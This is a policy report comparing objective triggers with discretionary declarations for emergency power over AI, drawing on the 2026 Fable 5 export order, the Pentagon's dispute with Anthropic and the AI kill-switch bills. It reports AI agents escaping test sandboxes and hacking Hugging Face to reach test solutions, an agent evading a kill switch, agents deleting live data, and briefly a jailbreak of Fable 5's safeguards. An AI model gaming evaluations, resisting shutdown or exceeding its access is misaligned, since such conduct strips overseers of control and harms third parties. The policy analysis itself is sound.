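# Objective triggers and discretionary declarations for invoking emergency authority over AI

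## Emergency powers in AI and two ways to trigger them

Emergency authority over AI is a power to act outside normal procedure for a limited time because of an urgent danger. A government might use it to shut down a model that attackers are exploiting, and the members of a joint project might use it to set aside their voting rules. The drafters of such a power can either specify in advance a condition that activates it or let an official decide at the time whether the danger exists.

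Suppose four governments run a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. Each can veto large training runs and the release of new models. One of the four reports that a rival state outside the project is three months from a breakthrough, and asks its partners to suspend the vetoes until the project has caught up. It will not show them all of the intelligence behind the report. If the report is right and the partners spend three months arguing, the rival makes the breakthrough first. If the report is wrong or exaggerated, the other three governments have given up their main control over the project to the partner that gains most from suspending the vetoes.

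A fast-track clause is a provision that suspends vetoes or normal review in this way. Its drafters could tie it to an objective trigger, which is a condition written in advance that switches the power on and that someone other than the power's user can check. Or they could tie it to a discretionary declaration, which is a named person's or body's judgment that an emergency exists. A hybrid trigger requires both a listed condition and someone's judgment that the facts meet it. Every design has a certifier, the person or body whose finding settles whether the condition holds, because even a written condition requires somebody to count, test or inspect. In the scenario, the partner that wants the power is also offering to be the certifier, which causes most of the trouble.

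Joint AGI projects are so far only proposals. One of the more concrete is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It describes a project with nine founding members, in which the United States holds 52% of the votes. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block one alone, as could any four founders together. Forethought lists bureaucracy, and the risk that it would make the project fall behind competitors, among the main drawbacks of an international project. In the introduction to the series, it proposes to address this by giving the other countries a say over only a small number of decisions and letting the United States run the project day to day. This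 reduces the demand for a fast-track clause but doesn't remove it, because deploying a model is a decision that a frightened government would want to hurry. The draft treaty in the note has no such clause.

### Stopping a system and speeding up a project

Shutting down a model and suspending partners' vetoes are both emergency powers. Either can be invoked when there is no emergency (a false alarm) or not invoked when there is one (a miss). The harm from each error depends on whether the power stops something or speeds it up.

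| | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a system | Users lose a service, the developer loses time and money, and a rival may gain ground | The system goes on doing harm, possibly past the point where anyone can stop it |
| Speeding up a project | Partners lose their vetoes, the project skips safety reviews, and the rival may speed up in response | The rival reaches the breakthrough first |

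A mistaken acceleration is harder to undo than a mistaken stop, which people can mostly reverse by switching the system back on. By the end of the three months, the project may have built its breakthrough without review and stored it in one partner's data centres, so restoring the vetoes would then achieve little.

Published designs reflect this difference. Forethought's plan gives the leaders of every founding member unconditional access to kill switches in the project's data centres, to guard against the United States taking full control once AGI exists. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project under the US government alone. It would let both technical staff and leadership start an emergency pause, but would require a positive case for safety before development moved to the next stage. However, if members need no reason to use a kill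 switch, one that has lost a vote on an unrelated matter could threaten to use it as leverage.

### What a trigger can measure

An objective trigger can measure inputs, capabilities, or outcomes. The main input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a system's developer used to train it. Capabilities are what the system can do, as measured by tests. Outcomes are events that have already happened, such as deaths, damage, or a system escaping human control.

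Inputs give the earliest warning, because a developer must plan the computation before there is a model to test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes a case for using compute to trigger a pause because it is objective and allows early intervention, but concedes that compute is an indirect proxy for risk. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10^22. They would rather limit what the trained system can do, but they note that nobody can confidently predict this before training.

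Compute also becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time, because better data, model designs and algorithms yield more capability from the same computation. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats compute as most useful for a first sorting of models that need a closer look. One alternative is "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for gains in algorithmic efficiency. Hastings-Woodhouse considers it the better guide to capability, but it is harder for outsiders to check because the people best placed to estimate those gains work for the developer.

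Test results measure danger more directly, but testers look only for dangers that somebody has thought of. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI developers' published capability thresholds differ substantially, and that there is no reliable way to confirm that a developer has crossed one. Some frameworks try to gain time by setting a warning line below the prohibited one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI in which "yellow lines" call for more oversight and "red lines" can halt development or release.

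Outcomes are usually the easiest trigger to verify, but they always come last. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, and a power triggered only by such a catastrophe can only limit further harm. Several laws therefore require reports of smaller or threatened harms. California requires a report within 24 hours of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These reports do not trigger emergency powers by themselves, but they give a certifier information to use.

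The partner's claim in the scenario fits none of these well, because "three months from a breakthrough" is a forecast about a system that no partner can test. Inputs are probably the only things a trigger can measure that outsiders could also observe in an uncooperative state. They could do so through chip supply chains, power consumption and informants, which are among the methods Scher and colleagues list for locating AI chips. A fast-track clause could name a quantity of chips, which would be checkable but wouldn't show how close the state is to a breakthrough, since a state with a large stock of chips could be three months or three years away.

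### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long debated the same choice as one between rules and standards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a court or official gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules are usually harder to write, because drafters must work out in advance what should count, while standards are usually harder to apply, because everyone they cover must guess what they require and an adjudicator must then decide. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily tell how it applies to what they are about to do.

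If a rule costs D more to draft than a standard and saves s each time someone applies it, the rule costs less overall when n × s is greater than D, where n is the number of applications. Speeding cases come in thousands, so n is large. An AI emergency may come once or never, which favours the standard. But s may be very large in an emergency, because applying a standard means a dispute among partners in the weeks when it would do the most harm. A rule can also shape behaviour without ever being applied, since partners and rivals know beforehand where the line is. For AI, two other considerations weigh more than cost.

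Discretionary declarations are better suited to novel emergencies, because drafters can only write triggers for emergencies they can imagine, and they imagine them poorly. Mengesha and colleagues cite the United Kingdom, where an influenza pandemic headed the national risk register from 2008 to 2020 and preparations did not anticipate the spread of infection by people without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19. A trigger written today for a dangerous AI system could fail in the same way if the harm came from something its indicators did not cover.

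Objective triggers suit parties that distrust one another, because they will not accept a discretionary judgment from the party that benefits from it. Scher and colleagues make this case for numerical caps in treaties, which prevent disputes over what qualitative wording means. They cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether someone has crossed it, can block coordinated action. Because a cap does not settle arguments about measurement, it works only to the extent that the parties trust whoever does the measuring.

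A joint AGI project has both problems in full, and drafters tend to mix the two approaches. The treaty by Scher and colleagues mostly sets numerical limits, and its executive council, at first the United States and China, decides by consensus, so each member has a veto. Yet the head of its technical body, the Director-General, may change the limits immediately where "inaction poses a security risk". The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. This is a discretionary declaration within a mostly rule-based treaty, and it is constrained by a time limit instead of a listed condition.

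### Where to draw the line

Any threshold on an imperfect measure trades false alarms against misses. Dangerous systems tend to use more compute and score higher on tests than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, so a lower threshold catches more of both and a higher one catches fewer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* compares three compute thresholds as of early 2025. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP was above the most advanced models of the time and would have let hard-to-predict new capabilities appear before anyone checked for them. A threshold of 10^25 was at the frontier, where models might already be dangerous, and 10^24 was the most cautious but risked needless burdens. Only a better measure reduces both errors at once, and an independent assessment body could attempt this by combining several assessors.

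The threshold for acting should depend on how bad each kind of error would be. Let M be how much worse it is to miss a real emergency than to act on it, and F how much worse it is to act on a false alarm than to do nothing. If p is the probability that the emergency is real, acting is better on average when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, which means p is greater than F / (F + M). If missing a runaway system would be nine times as bad as shutting down a harmless one, any chance above 10% justifies the shutdown. If racing ahead without safety review on a false report would be as bad as losing to the rival, the partners should give up their vetoes only when the report is more likely true than not.

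The numbers are invented, and in a real dispute the parties would disagree about them too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns thresholds that bring in outside auditors, notes that some stakeholders will be more willing to tolerate unnecessary audits, and others to tolerate dangerous systems going unaudited. In a joint project, a partner that fears the rival most will set M high, while one that fears its own ally or the technology most will set F high. They could read the same intelligence report, agree that it is 40% likely to be true, and still vote differently. Setting the threshold in advance at least makes them argue about this before they know whom it will favour.

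### How each approach can be gamed

Gaming here means influencing the measure, the evidence or the timing to cause or prevent an invocation. The obvious way to game a rule is to stay under its threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) addresses this for compute limits, which offer a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to sort models. A developer therefore knows exactly where to stop. Closing the gaps takes detailed drafting, as the definitions in Scher and colleagues' treaty show. They count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, so that a developer cannot relabel part of a run. Further training of existing models has its own lower cap of 10^23 operations. Operations are counted at their half-precision equivalent or as a raw total, whichever is higher, which removes the incentive to pick the number format that gives the smaller figure.

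A party that wants the emergency can trigger the rule on purpose. If a fast-track clause opened whenever the rival came within six months of the project, a partner that disliked the vetoes could let the project's own work slow down until the gap narrowed to six months. The rival might also announce an exaggerated result, hoping to panic the project into dropping its safety reviews.

Shaping the measurement is a subtler way to control a trigger. Whoever chooses the test, or decides how hard to push a model to show what it can do, has considerable control over the score. Vague thresholds make this easier. Hastings-Woodhouse noted in September 2025 that xAI had named the benchmarks it would use to track dangerous capabilities but not the scores that would trigger a response. Without set scores, the company can decide after testing whether to respond, which is closer to a declaration than to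 a rule. The power to revise a threshold has a similar effect, because an official who may lower a limit overnight can create a breach at will. Still, given the pace of AI, it is hard to dispute the recommendation in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested from Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, for mechanisms to update both the values and the metrics.

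Declarations are typically abused through pretext, where the declared reason is not the real one. The partner in the scenario may believe its own report, or may be using a frightening report to seek sole control of the project. Secret evidence makes it hard to tell which is true. A time limit helps less if the declarer can renew the declaration when it expires, and the draft treaty leaves open whether the Director-General could issue a new change on the thirty-first day.

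An official can also refuse to declare an emergency. The Director-General owes the post to the two governments on the council and needs their support for a second term, and so has a reason not to declare an emergency that either would dislike. The three partner governments that would lose their vetoes also have a motive to find the evidence insufficient, even when it is good.

One remedy is to separate the person who raises an alarm from the one who passes it on. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modeling this on the CRITIC system, which US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the President and other top officials. According to a 1979 account, any government official could write such a message, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it to its recipients. The system cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to under one in its first year, so a gatekeeper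 need not be slow. But the agency's job was to control transmission. Judging whether an ally's claim about a rival is true, with that ally in the room, is harder, so CRITIC's speed is weak evidence that such a judgment could be made quickly.

There is some record of how these problems play out in practice, but for AI it is short. It includes the US order that took Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, the shutdown bills of the same year, company commitments that depend on a rival's progress or on reaching AGI, independent capability tests, and limits on training compute. Most of these show how people have designed triggers, and few show what happens after an invocation. Three older regimes supply some of what is missing. A single complaint brought back UN sanctions on Iran. In pandemic finance, official health declarations and bonds with written payout conditions applied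 to the same outbreaks. Bank supervisors have for decades used numerical capital triggers alongside emergency exceptions that rest on judgment.

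## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order that led Anthropic, an American AI developer, to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. The order was close to a pure discretionary declaration because the official who issued it named no measurable condition and could end the restriction whenever he chose, which he did after 18 days.

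### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of the episode, explains that the two share one underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners doing defensive cybersecurity work. It offered Fable 5 to the public behind classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling help with a cyberattack. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the safety of the public version depended on its safeguards.

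Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round those safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, that the company refused, and that export control was a reluctant last resort (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Neither of Anthropic's public statements mentions such a request.

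At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times published its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model. The requirement applied "until further notice" and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

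### The legal power behind the letter

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers export controls, the rules on what US companies may send abroad. It normally changes those rules by publishing a proposal and taking comments. It can also send one company a confidential "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to have a licence for a particular item. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, the order against Claude Fable 5 was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

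The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It lets BIS require a licence when BIS sees an unacceptable risk that an item will be used for, or diverted to, such a purpose. Lutnick also cited a statute allowing "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. This looks like a hybrid trigger, but Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence use Fable 5 would serve, and his order covered Canadians as well as Russians.

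The essay also questions whether sending a prompt and reading the reply counts as an export, since the user never receives the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Commerce could answer that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by training their own systems on its replies. But BIS has previously treated potential access to technology alone as not an export, which weakens that answer. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

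Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that Commerce's letter had gone through no interagency review and needed none, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, so Commerce needed less agreement to cut off a model worldwide than it would ordinarily seek before licensing a single export. Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies.

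Court review after an order is also limited. Congress exempted most actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Challengers can therefore mainly argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated.

### The evidence and the case for acting

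Commerce gave no evidence in the letter. That evening, Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. It later found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of the exploit. If those tests are right, attackers could already do with other models what the reported jailbreak allowed, and they still could after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

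Anthropic ran these tests itself, with a lot of revenue at stake, and they show only that this particular finding was minor. Officials could reasonably have worried that people who had got round the safeguards within days of release would soon get further, and the safeguards were restricting Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic had conceded at launch that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. If a serious attack through Fable 5 would be fifty times as bad as a few weeks without the model, then by the break-even formula for false alarms and misses, a chance of attack of about 2% would justify a temporary stop. These figures are invented, but an official reasoning this way could act on weak evidence in good faith.

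The government also has a good argument for acting quickly, because ordinary rulemaking would have left the three-day-old model online for months. It can justify secrecy too, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. Neither argument explains why Commerce gave no written details to Anthropic, the company best placed to repair the fault. Rozenshtein points out that the ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed for the repair, so it may even have slowed the work.

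It is also unclear who assessed the danger. Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment would be a poor basis for shutting the model down if CAISI had reached it before the order, but Anthropic gives no date for the tests, so CAISI may have reached it only afterward.

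### How the order ended

Lutnick relaxed the restrictions in a second letter on 26 June, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. He determined that appropriate safeguards were in place and dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The list covered more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed blocked until 30 June, when Commerce lifted the remaining controls, and customers regained access the next day.

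By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, at the price of flagging more harmless coding requests. It had also made four undertakings:

- Government evaluators will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.
- Anthropic will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
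- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

The classifier was the only part of Anthropic's offer that directly fixed the reported fault. The promise of early access closely resembles the voluntary scheme in President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which let developers show models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's distribution if they do not follow that path. The emergency power thus gave the government leverage to enforce a scheme it had just described as voluntary. Anthropic may not have minded much, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that the government should have the power to block models that a third-party assessment found unacceptably risky, but a company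 that wanted less oversight would have faced the same pressure.

Outsiders could not check whether the order's trigger had been met, because Lutnick stated no criterion for imposing the control. He also stated no criterion for lifting it and set no expiry date, so Anthropic had to find out by negotiation what would be enough. The order was probably short because the government, Rozenshtein writes, had reason to fear that a prolonged ban would shake confidence in the American AI industry. That fear is a weak safeguard, because it would protect a small developer much less than a company with hundreds of millions of users.

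Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of proportionate remedies and of a trusted, standard process for evaluating risks. Anthropic is drafting part of such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They propose to score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could find the technique. A government could include a minimum score in a trigger. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June finding would score low on new capability. However, the companies writing the scale are the ones the trigger would bind, and a certifier would still need reliable tests to apply it.

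### The Pentagon's designation and the problem of pretext

The order seems more likely to have been a genuine but hasty alarm than a pure pretext, though the government has disclosed too little for an outsider to be sure. Some people suspected that the jailbreak was a pretext because Anthropic was already fighting the government in court when the order arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. But a department other than Defense issued the order, a real report from an outside company prompted it, and it ended soon after Anthropic had a fix. OpenAI also went through government reviews of one of its models, and described the process as unsustainable.

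Judges have examined the government's motive in its earlier dispute with Anthropic. From the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

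Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March under two statutes. Section 3252 of the military code defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) extends the definition to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Under both, the Secretary must find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. For FASCSA, Hegseth also found an "urgent national security interest" in acting immediately. These are hybrid triggers, but the Secretary who wanted to use the power also certified that its conditions were met.

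Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on its main claims on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) compared the government's declared reason with what officials had done. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations, but the government later conceded that the company had no access to models once they were deployed. No one recorded what less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered.

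Lin also found the officials' conduct inconsistent with a genuine belief that Anthropic might poison its own software. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat. The day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were negotiating, saying, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos models. These actions, together with public posts attacking Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology, persuaded Lin that officials were punishing the company for criticising them.

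The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached a different result under FASCSA on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a 2–1 majority, held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks and that the statute required no bad motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he found "ample support" for the Pentagon's concern that a defence system relying on Claude might fail to engage. He rejected the free-speech claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy.

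Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. This gives the Pentagon good reason to worry and to buy from another supplier, which Lin accepted it was free to do, but it does not justify forbidding every military contractor to deal with Anthropic on unrelated business. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that contractors would now have to accept a Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

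Much of the disagreement came from how Congress worded the condition. A judge can find that a domestic company in a contract dispute is not an "adversary". But on Katsas's reading of "manipulate", almost any developer that trains its model to refuse some requests could meet the definition. A broad condition makes pretext harder to detect, because the declared reason can be true even when it isn't the real one. Drafters of a hybrid trigger therefore gain little from listing a condition that the target nearly always satisfies.

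On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

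Lutnick's letter gave no reason, so a judge would have had less evidence of his motive. Lin could infer a hidden motive because officials had written down a reason that she could compare with their emails and public posts. Courts may also act too late. Lin first ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, 27 days after the announcements, which was fast for a court but longer than the Fable order lasted. The D.C. Circuit declined to intervene in April. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a conflict.

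## The emergency shutdown bills of 2026

The Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 offline using a power that Congress had written to control exports, and legislators soon proposed powers designed for AI. On 23 July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model after certain incidents. Other members of Congress, a panel advising California's governor, British parliamentarians and Anthropic have proposed competing designs. None of the US proposals had become law by the end of November 2026.

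Most of the designs use outcome triggers. An incident in July is a good test of them because it alarmed legislators but caused less harm than most of the designs require.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in a supposedly isolated environment. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. They exploited a series of vulnerabilities in OpenAI's research environment and Hugging Face's systems until they reached a production database that held the test's solutions. At least one of the vulnerabilities was previously unknown, according to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*.

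OpenAI stressed that the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The models were therefore doing the kind of thing OpenAI had asked for, but against a target it had not authorised. Anthropic and Meta later admitted that their agents had also escaped test environments and breached other companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes another case, in which an OpenAI agent did not respond to a "kill switch", got past several fail-safes and ran until somebody intervened manually.

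### Which developers the Kill Switch Act covers

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company that operates a sufficiently large AI system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system is large enough if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

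These thresholds are harder to check than they look because the wording leaves gaps. The revenue test refers to money from "such technology" in the previous year. If that means a single model, one released in June 2026 would have no 2025 revenue, and the newest systems would fall outside the emergency power when people understand them least. A court might instead count revenue from all of the developer's large models. The compute test also loosens over time. If cloud prices halve, a developer could train a model with twice as much compute and stay below the $100 million threshold.

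The Secretary could fix both gaps, because the bill requires the Secretary to update the two definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. Each update would have to take into account the cost to small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work could advance dangerous capabilities, and how developers release their models. But the Secretary would also determine the cloud price, and so would control much of the measurement used to decide who is subject to the power.

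A company that meets both tests would have to maintain the technical ability to stop its model from running, cut off users, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down entirely. It would also have to report a listed incident within 15 days of learning about it. Lieu argues that the shutdown requirement alone fills a gap, since no law currently requires AI companies to maintain a means of shutting down their own systems.

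### The listed incidents

The bill lists four kinds of incident, and none of them counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
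- Loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's thresholds for deaths and dollar losses are an ordinary outcome trigger. An outsider can count deaths, though people will argue over their causes. If an AI agent disables a payment network for a day, one economist might count only repair costs and another might add every lost sale, and their totals could easily fall on opposite sides of $100 million. The bill also doesn't explicitly require the harm to come from a single event, so ten deaths spread over a year, after a chatbot gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, might be enough.

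The concealment and loss-of-control triggers require no harm, so they could let the government act before anyone is hurt, but they are much less precise. Business Today reports that AI coding agents have run unauthorised destructive commands on companies' live data. An agent that deletes a customer's database to finish a task faster is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended, and the Secretary could call that a loss of control. If so, the Secretary could probably find a qualifying incident at any large developer in any month. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic showed the same weakness.

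The concealment condition has a different problem. It can catch only failed attempts, because a model that successfully hides its actions leaves the Secretary with nothing to find. The condition is still useful, since a clumsy attempt may come before a skilful one, but an absence of reports would be weak evidence that models are not hiding their actions.

### How the Secretary would decide

The Act has a hybrid trigger because the power requires both a listed incident and the Secretary's determination that it has occurred. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the power as applying to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill is narrower and requires that an incident "has occurred". Lieu cited Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as one reason for the bill, but the Amazon researchers' jailbreak report that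 led to the June order would probably not have met the bill's conditions.

Before making the determination, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can block it. The order must be proportionate to the incident. For less severe cases, under the bill, the Secretary should consider requiring developers to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities or move the services that depend on it to a backup.

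A developer has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary, who also issued the order, then has five days to answer, and the petition is denied if no answer comes. The developer also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

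The bill would leave more evidence for a court than the June order did. The Secretary would have to report the determination to Congress, though without a deadline. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and its records of what the system did, so a judge could compare the declared incident with those records. But the bill repeats the June order's other main defect, because orders under it would have no expiry date and the Secretary would not have to say what would end them. Since the same official would decide whether the condition is met, choose the remedy and hear the first appeal, a time limit would matter more here than in most rival designs.

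### Rival designs

The most detailed alternative to the Kill Switch Act is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the same day. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary would need a written finding of an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute to that risk by helping someone make or release a weapon, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

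A threshold such as 50 deaths is less objective when applied before an attack, because the deaths can only be forecast. Experts who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about whether someone will soon use it that way. The Kill Switch Act's triggers mostly depend on what has already happened, while the FRONTIER Act's depend on what is about to happen. The FRONTIER Act therefore allows earlier action but relies more on the certifier's judgment.

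The FRONTIER Act would limit that judgment by making every order temporary. Commerce could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, usually after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days, and Commerce could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. These rules address most of the problems with the June order.

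The bill also makes this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave another reason, such as possible military-intelligence use by a foreign state, might still be able to use export controls, as Commerce did in June.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft, the AEGIS Act, which uses similar numbers but leaves the final decision to a court. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that outside evaluators would periodically assess developers and tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Commerce would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other department could suspend one. The power would be difficult to use as a pretext, since the government would have to persuade someone outside the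 executive branch before acting, but suspending a model would also take longer. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design, which in June would have required Commerce to show a judge that a narrow jailbreak threatened dozens of lives or a billion dollars in damage.

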